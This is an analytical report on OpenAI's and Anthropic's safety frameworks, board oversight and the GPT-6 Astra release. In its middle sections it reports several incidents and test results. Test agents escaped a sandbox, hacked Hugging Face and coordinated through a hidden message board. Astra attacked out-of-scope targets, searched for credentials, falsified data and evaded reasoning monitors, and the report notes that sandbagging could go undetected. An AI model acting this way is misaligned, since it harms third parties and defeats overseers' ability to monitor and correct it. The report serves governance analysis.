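OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

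The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can use a different model. If attackers can get instructions for making a nerve agent from a rival's unprotected model, blocking those instructions in OpenAI's model mostly affects legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

One problem with the clause is the word "meaningfully". Suppose a rival's model creates a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would triple OpenAI's contribution but raise the total only from 4.1% to 4.3%. Any addition will seem smaller if the rival is more reckless. And because OpenAI only has to stay more protective than that rival, the least careful developer could set the minimum standard.

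Requiring a public acknowledgement is a useful check because critics could then challenge the company's reasoning. But OpenAI may be able to reach the same result without one, because its advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case. OpenAI does not attach the clause's conditions to that judgement. The clause also does not require the board's approval, which Magic's policy required for any change to its threshold.

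### Who recommends, who decides and what the board sees

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership makes the final decision on every release and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course.

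The advisory group can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, but these delay a release only if the chief executive agrees to wait. He can also decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This was already true in 2023, but the second version changed how much the directors would hear.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and the board | No schedule for reports to the board |
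| Advisory group's recommendation | Goes to leadership, with a copy to the board | Goes to leadership |
| Supporting documents | The board receives them without having to ask | The committee can require them |
| Choice of advisory group members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the tests and safeguards | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

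In practice, OpenAI may well send the committee more than the second version requires, and it may have sent the board less than the first required. But the current text entitles directors only to "visibility into processes" and to whatever they think to request. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, so on paper an engineer and a director both have to know that there is something to ask for.

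### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and obtained conditions that strengthened the committee's position.

The Delaware attorney general stated that the committee has the power to stop a release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The 2025 framework is less direct, since it lets the committee review decisions but leaves it to the board to reverse them. OpenAI originally proposed an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain.

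Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further conditions, including that OpenAI give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. The nonprofit also had one year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, counts as one of the two because he is only an observer on the company's board. The deadline for the second passed in late October 2026.

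Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This strong rule would give a director a good answer to colleagues who complained about the cost of a delay. However, it binds the board, and the chief executive normally makes the release decision before the board looks at it.

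Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. A lack of public clashes is weak evidence, since a committee that can block a launch may get what it wants in private, or it may never object. Outsiders could tell which was true only if OpenAI published what the committee asked for and what it got.

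### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its first policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers than the Preparedness Framework does. It covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new policy also brings back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI has not yet defined levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand.

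Another category is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but not as well as experts | Deceives people only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
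| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Monitoring becomes less informative as a model moves up these tiers. A month without alarms is decent evidence that nothing went wrong with a Tier 1 model, but almost no evidence of that for a Tier 3 model, because by definition the monitors could have missed the problem. The number of alarms might therefore fall as the danger grows, which would mislead a board that tracked only that number.

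The tiers also combine skill and stealth, so it is unclear where OpenAI would place a model that outperforms experts but shows no ability to deceive. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement. The tiers have no specific safeguards, so a director who learned that a model had reached Tier 2 would not know from the policy what had to happen next.

OpenAI decides whether residual risk is acceptable by considering the scale and probability of the harm, comparing the model with the tiers and adding a safety margin. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold.

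Those written conditions could help directors see when to reconsider a decision. If the justification for a hacking model depends on only vetted security firms using it, a plan to open it to the public should prompt a new review of the decision. But the framework never gives a number for acceptable risk, so it lacks the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues consider essential. The committee could confirm that a justification exists but could not check it against a limit.

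Under the section on allocation of responsibility, OpenAI OpCo LLC, the operating company, is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code, with its own board overseeing risk for that purpose. The section does not name the people who decide on a release, and instead refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee receives material changes to the new policy, but OpenAI makes no similar promise about the risk reports on individual models.

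### The revision promised in August 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, after early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI again promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The revision would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way.

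OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. *Path to Astra*, its 1 September announcement that it had classed Astra as Critical, still linked to the April 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the company's safeguards from research to release, but it is separate from the framework. OpenAI therefore seems to have classed its first model as Critical before making the update it had expected to make beforehand.

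The August post describes new practices. For example, if monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is much more specific than anything in the 2025 framework about models still in training. It would be firmer as part of the framework, because the advisory group would then have to review any proposal to change it.

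A revision would also need to specify who compiles the overall assessment. The 2023 version gave that job to the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Jain could presumably combine their findings for the board, but the published policies do not require her to.

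### Should one person be able to overrule the advisers?

One objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that the chief executive, who can overrule the safety advisers, also answers for the company's revenue. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and chair and decides after a year whether to keep them, so a member who objects to every launch may not be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so a recommendation to release could reach the chief executive even if most members had doubts.

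There is a reasonable case for a single decision-maker, though. If ten people had to approve each release, each could later blame the other nine, whereas the board knows whom to question about one person's decision. Stelling and colleagues found that many developers leave it unclear who has the final say, and OpenAI at least avoids that. Acting alone can also serve safety, because a chief executive who learns of a serious flaw can withdraw a model without waiting for a meeting. The advisers also assess only some of the relevant considerations. A delay might leave hospitals without a tool that finds security flaws in their software, and someone has to weigh that against the risk of misuse.

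The case depends on the board being able to hold that person to account, which it can do only if it knows about the disagreement. Under the 2023 rules, the advisory group's chair sent the board a copy of each recommendation, so directors could see when the chief executive had rejected one. Under the 2025 rules, directors can still reverse his decision, but they may not know he has rejected a recommendation. By the time they find out, millions of people may be using the model, and withdrawing it would not undo an attack already carried out with its help.

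OpenAI could fix this without giving the advisers a veto. If the chief executive rejected a recommendation to delay or restrict a release, the advisory group's chair would send the recommendation and the chief executive's reasons to the Safety and Security Committee, and the launch would wait a few days for its reply. The chief executive would still make the decision and could still stop a model immediately in an emergency.

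## How OpenAI judged whether it was ready for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, so its release is the best public test yet of whether OpenAI's own assessment can slow the company down. OpenAI released the model four weeks after first suspecting that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. During those weeks, the company held back some training and tightened its security. OpenAI has published much about the model and its safeguards, but very little about its directors' role.

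### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

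OpenAI staff said at a security conference on 5 August that, for months before the hack, the agents had cooperated by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini's magazine that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release.

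The finding about Astra came from separate tests. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

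The remaining steps followed quickly:

- On 18 August, OpenAI told the public about the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted that run under new security requirements.
- On 1 September, it classed Astra as Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September, it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities.

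OpenAI's comments on 1 September suggest that the large run was for future versions of Astra. If so, holding it back slowed the next model more than the one OpenAI released that week. The company also kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after the release decision.

### What Astra could do

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, and must build an attack. It gets five attempts and earns full marks for a flaw if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. The score measures how well Astra exploits flaws that others had already found, not whether it can find new ones or break into a complete browser.

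OpenAI thinks the 100% may be inflated. In one task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra again did much better than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

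Two longer experiments are better evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

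Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can reach Critical by developing attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's published experiments covered one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results were weaker. A company that wanted to rate the model High could have used these limits as a justification. OpenAI chose Critical, which brought heavier obligations, and that counts in favour of its assessment.

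In the other two categories, Astra rated High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI self-improvement.

### How well the safeguards worked

Most of the published safeguard results compare Astra with Sol, and Astra did better in all of the ones below.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests for help with hacking | 91.5% | 59% |
| Tried to attack a forbidden target planted in a hacking test | 0% | 56% |
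| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 flags | 73 flags |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |

The refusal test used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get round the defences of earlier GPT models. This design partly explains Sol's low score. OpenAI turned off its product filters, so the scores apply to the models alone. It took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

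Astra still gave unsafe help in response to about one prompt in twelve. If the odds were the same each time, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The product filters are meant to catch such cases. Four outside companies attacked the model with its safeguards in place and found no way through that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways through, which OpenAI says it then addressed.

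OpenAI picked the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second target, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding test system, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside its assignment. Without their production safeguards, Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a slightly revised test three weeks later, the rates were 59.6% for Sol and again zero for Astra.

This result is encouraging because OpenAI built the test to resemble the conditions of the July incident and did not train Astra on similar honeypots. But the test covers only two planted services. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to make clear that finding no failures in these tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

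The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found failures elsewhere. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. Other AI models simulated all the targets, so nobody was harmed. The institute does not know whether Astra behaved this way because it suspected a simulation.

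Astra left the planted services alone in every run, but it attacked other forbidden targets in 12% of runs when the rules were vague. This makes it hard to treat the honeypot score as a general measure of obedience. A director who saw only that score of zero would have overestimated how reliably Astra obeys rules.

The last two rows of the table also have caveats. For the coding tasks, OpenAI replayed past work by its own employees with each model and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra took fewer of these actions than Sol overall, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Apollo Research, which ran the data test, had access to Astra for three days. It did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might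 be in a test.

### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI published two figures about its new monitoring of models in training and testing. The first is that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is good evidence that the company was willing to commit substantial computing power to monitoring, but it doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitors catch.

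The second figure is a 30-minute target for raising an alert. The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system detects something concerning, so the target does not cover anything the system misses. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which means an agent could continue for about an hour after its first detected misstep. That may be soon enough to interrupt a 12-hour attack on an operating system, but not to stop an agent from deleting files. OpenAI has published the target but not how often it meets it.

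How much OpenAI monitors probably matters more than either number. Before the incident, OpenAI focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol. Astra models also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use them, and their use was restricted at first.

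Based on its own retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that its existing product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is meant to reassure customers, but it is uncomfortable for the company's managers because, if it is right, OpenAI was running powerful agents without working protections it already had. No test of the model's abilities would have revealed that problem. Someone would have had to check which safeguards were switched on in OpenAI's own laboratories.

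A new internal test shows why this kind of check has become more urgent. OpenAI set its models 22 challenges based on the types of software that help contain AI agents in its own systems. Astra broke through 10 and Sol only one. OpenAI says further layers of protection surround this software, but the software itself became much less effective within one generation of models, although nobody had changed it.

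The safeguards for customers have gaps too. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs of unauthorised behaviour while it works, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some requests from software developers, the system can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

### The indicator that got worse

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. It depends largely on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than Sol's, and that Astra was better at avoiding detection when testers told it to try. Monitors given both the model's actions and its reasoning generally did much better than monitors given only the reasoning.

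OpenAI disclosed this on release day as one of the seven main points in its *Safety overview* (2026). It argued that it could go ahead because Astra was also less likely than Sol to misbehave, and because it regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

That argument is reasonable as long as the evidence of good behaviour does not depend on monitoring, but some of it does. In its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI counted flags raised by a monitor that read the models' reasoning, so a model whose reasoning is less informative could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The honeypot test is less vulnerable to this because an attack on a planted service is easy to see.

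The decline also affects the capability ratings. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed on tests. In the experiments behind this conclusion, OpenAI told Astra to underperform, so the results are evidence that it can do so, but not that it is inclined to. Still, a low capability score is less reassuring than it used to be if a model could produce one on purpose.

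OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned. It has not said what the limit is. Without a stated limit, a board could not tell how close Astra came to it or whether the next model has passed it.

### Below High in self-improvement, and "the AGI era"

Of the three categories OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement is the most relevant to readiness for human-level AI, because a model that could do the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of more powerful models. OpenAI rated Astra below High in this category. A model rated High would help OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

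The most realistic of the five tests behind this rating used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, better than Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The other tests included writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware and improving the training of small language models.

It is a little surprising that a model could fix most of these bugs and still provide less help than a mid-career engineer. One explanation is that debugging is only part of an engineer's job. OpenAI notes, for instance, that tuning a small training run does not show that a model can plan and operate a large one. But High is defined by how much the model helps researchers, which none of the five tests measures directly. A survey of how much faster teams worked with Astra would have come closer to measuring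 this.

On the day OpenAI published this rating, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Discussing whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model," according to Fried. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

OpenAI's published assessment does not address whether Brockman was right, because the Preparedness Framework covers three ways a model could contribute to severe harm, not the economic test in the company's charter. Brockman also cited Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, but none of the Preparedness ratings use that test. One expert quoted by Information Age questioned why economic value should define general intelligence.

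Both statements can be true, since a model might do most office work well and still add little to AI research. The rating is more useful to a board because it determines which safeguards the company needs, but it may not stay below High for long. According to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), OpenAI has predicted that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months.

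### What the board did

The Safety Advisory Group used OpenAI's internal report on the safeguards in making its recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI does not appear to have published the recommendation, or anything about what the board's Safety and Security Committee saw, asked for or decided.

In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1, and would keep receiving regular reports on new models. That practice may well have continued, in which case the directors saw Astra's results before the launch. But OpenAI has released no similar statement about Astra, its first Critical model and a far more dangerous one than o1.

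The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has also been discreet. Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. According to Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, he had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 11 September 2026. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

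Six days after the release, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) quotes him saying that rapid progress had made the committee's job "more important and more challenging than ever". In his own statement, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices.

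Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot apply that standard to the committee's handling of Astra.

Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. But the review was voluntary and explicitly not an approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

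### Did the assessment work?

One reading of these events is that OpenAI's internal assessment worked as intended. Tests found a dangerous ability before release, and the company told the public within a day and stopped work that did not meet its security standards. Its competitors did not pause their work. Anthropic said its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

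A less flattering reading is that an accident exposed the problem, and OpenAI then set a new standard, changed its controls and declared the standard met within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether the company had caught the danger in time, and noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks.

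The dates favour the second reading for the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. When it announced the pause, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the incident came first. OpenAI had also already rated Sol High in cybersecurity, but that rating did not lead the company to monitor all of its test runs or to discover the agents' message board.

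The first reading better fits what happened to Astra. Because of the August finding, OpenAI added monitoring of the model, stopped some work on it and delayed its release, and Astra had played no part in the incident. OpenAI might have been less cautious without the July embarrassment, but its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

But the framework had not specified those safeguards, so OpenAI had to write the requirements while Astra was on hold. The company has not published what result would have led it to hold Astra back, such as a maximum rate of honeypot attacks or a minimum level of monitorability. Outside testers examined the model and its refusals, but OpenAI has not published an independent check of the new security in its training systems. The statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is therefore mostly the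 company's judgement of its own work.

A later decision suggests that the standard was meaningful. In late September, OpenAI chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's assessments can stop a launch, since a company gives up more by withholding a finished model than by delaying one for a few weeks. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had made the bar public before the model failed to meet it.

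## Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI and Anthropic both assess each new model before releasing it. Every few months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on all its models together. Its policy includes a numerical threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research, a risk that can grow inside the company even if it releases nothing. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the speed-up was still below the threshold. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the question at the company, found that the August report understated the speed-up. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold.

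### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on, and the automation of research.

For each threat, a risk report sets out what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify that risk, and disclose where its safeguards have departed from its previous report. It must publish a report every three to six months. The reports must also cover some models that only Anthropic's own staff use, including any that do large-scale research without human direction.

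The August report shows why the rule about departures matters. Anthropic disclosed that its filters for bioweapons requests had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when it ran agents without protections it already had. A board would miss both failures if its scorecard listed safeguards without showing whether they were switched on.

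Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had at first doubted the value of these reports but now thought he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to. He added that this assumed the company was not silently leaving out the worst information.

### Who decides and what the directors receive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts, handles reports of violations and interprets unclear passages in the policy. Specialists at the company draft each risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which plans can go ahead.

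They do not have to send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until after that. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in an October 2026 article on the company's share structure.

| | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
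| Risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Must approve it | Must approve it |
| Outside review of a report | Gives advice on the choice of reviewer | Must approve the reviewer and can demand a review |
| Violations of the policy | Receives quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No specified role |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve them | Gives advice |

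Anthropic's directors receive the full report without having to ask for it, which is more than OpenAI's 2025 framework guarantees its board. But the August report was 186 pages long, and the policy does not require a short summary that directors could compare with the previous one.

Anthropic's rule about competitors is also stronger than OpenAI's. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Trust. OpenAI's competitor clause has no such requirement. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably decides whether the comparison plays a "major role" in the argument, and the officer's own decision would then need the directors' approval.

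Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing for its stock market listing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### What version 3 changed about pausing

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did, though this was never quite a promise to stop. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not introduce immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

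Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

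The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
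- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that is probably most likely, in which several companies are close together in AI development and none knows how good the others' safeguards are. Anthropic previously had to have adequate safeguards before it went ahead, so uncertainty favoured waiting. It now has to delay only when there is good evidence about competitors, so uncertainty favours continuing.

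Mowshowitz objected that in the stock market filing, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would adopt other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. As he reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that the conditions for a delay have not been met.

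Anthropic's reasoning still has some force. A pause by one company might slow the world's progress very little, and directors are better off with an honest statement than with a promise that managers expect to break. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but a board cannot enforce that freedom the way it could enforce a promise to pause.

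### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out its previous research threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The current threshold is about whole teams. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Acceleration is dramatic if all of these conditions hold:

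- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more computing power would not count.
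- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at double the rate needs an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

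The words "or expects" let the company act early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a better benchmark score shows that the research behind it has already sped up, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late.

Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February. In version 3.1, it specified that AI has to double the rate of progress in capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, it excluded cases in which AI only prevents a slowdown. For example, if progress would fall to half its usual rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the usual rate, AI has doubled the rate but Anthropic has not met the threshold. Anthropic explains that progress in such cases may stay steady instead of speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

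The distinction is sensible, and Anthropic published both changes with its reasons. But each change ruled out an interpretation under which the company would have met the threshold sooner, and Anthropic made both while its own research was speeding up. Directors who have to approve such changes should ask for the latest figures under both the old and new definitions.

### Why the speed-up is hard to measure

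Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so the company has to estimate it. It also has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of hiring and buying more chips. The obvious measurements, such as how much code people write or how productive they feel, don't measure the speed of progress.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

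Surveys are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures. In its May review of Anthropic's first risk report, from February, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its models, but METR thought the results were little help in assessing the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

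Even a perfect measure of productivity would have to be converted into a rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through this conversion. With the figures from Anthropic's example, an 81-fold gain in a year in which computing power still grows threefold requires the company's methods to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81). Methods normally become three times as efficient each year, so this is three years of normal progress (3 × 3 × 3), and the company must find improvements three times as fast as before.

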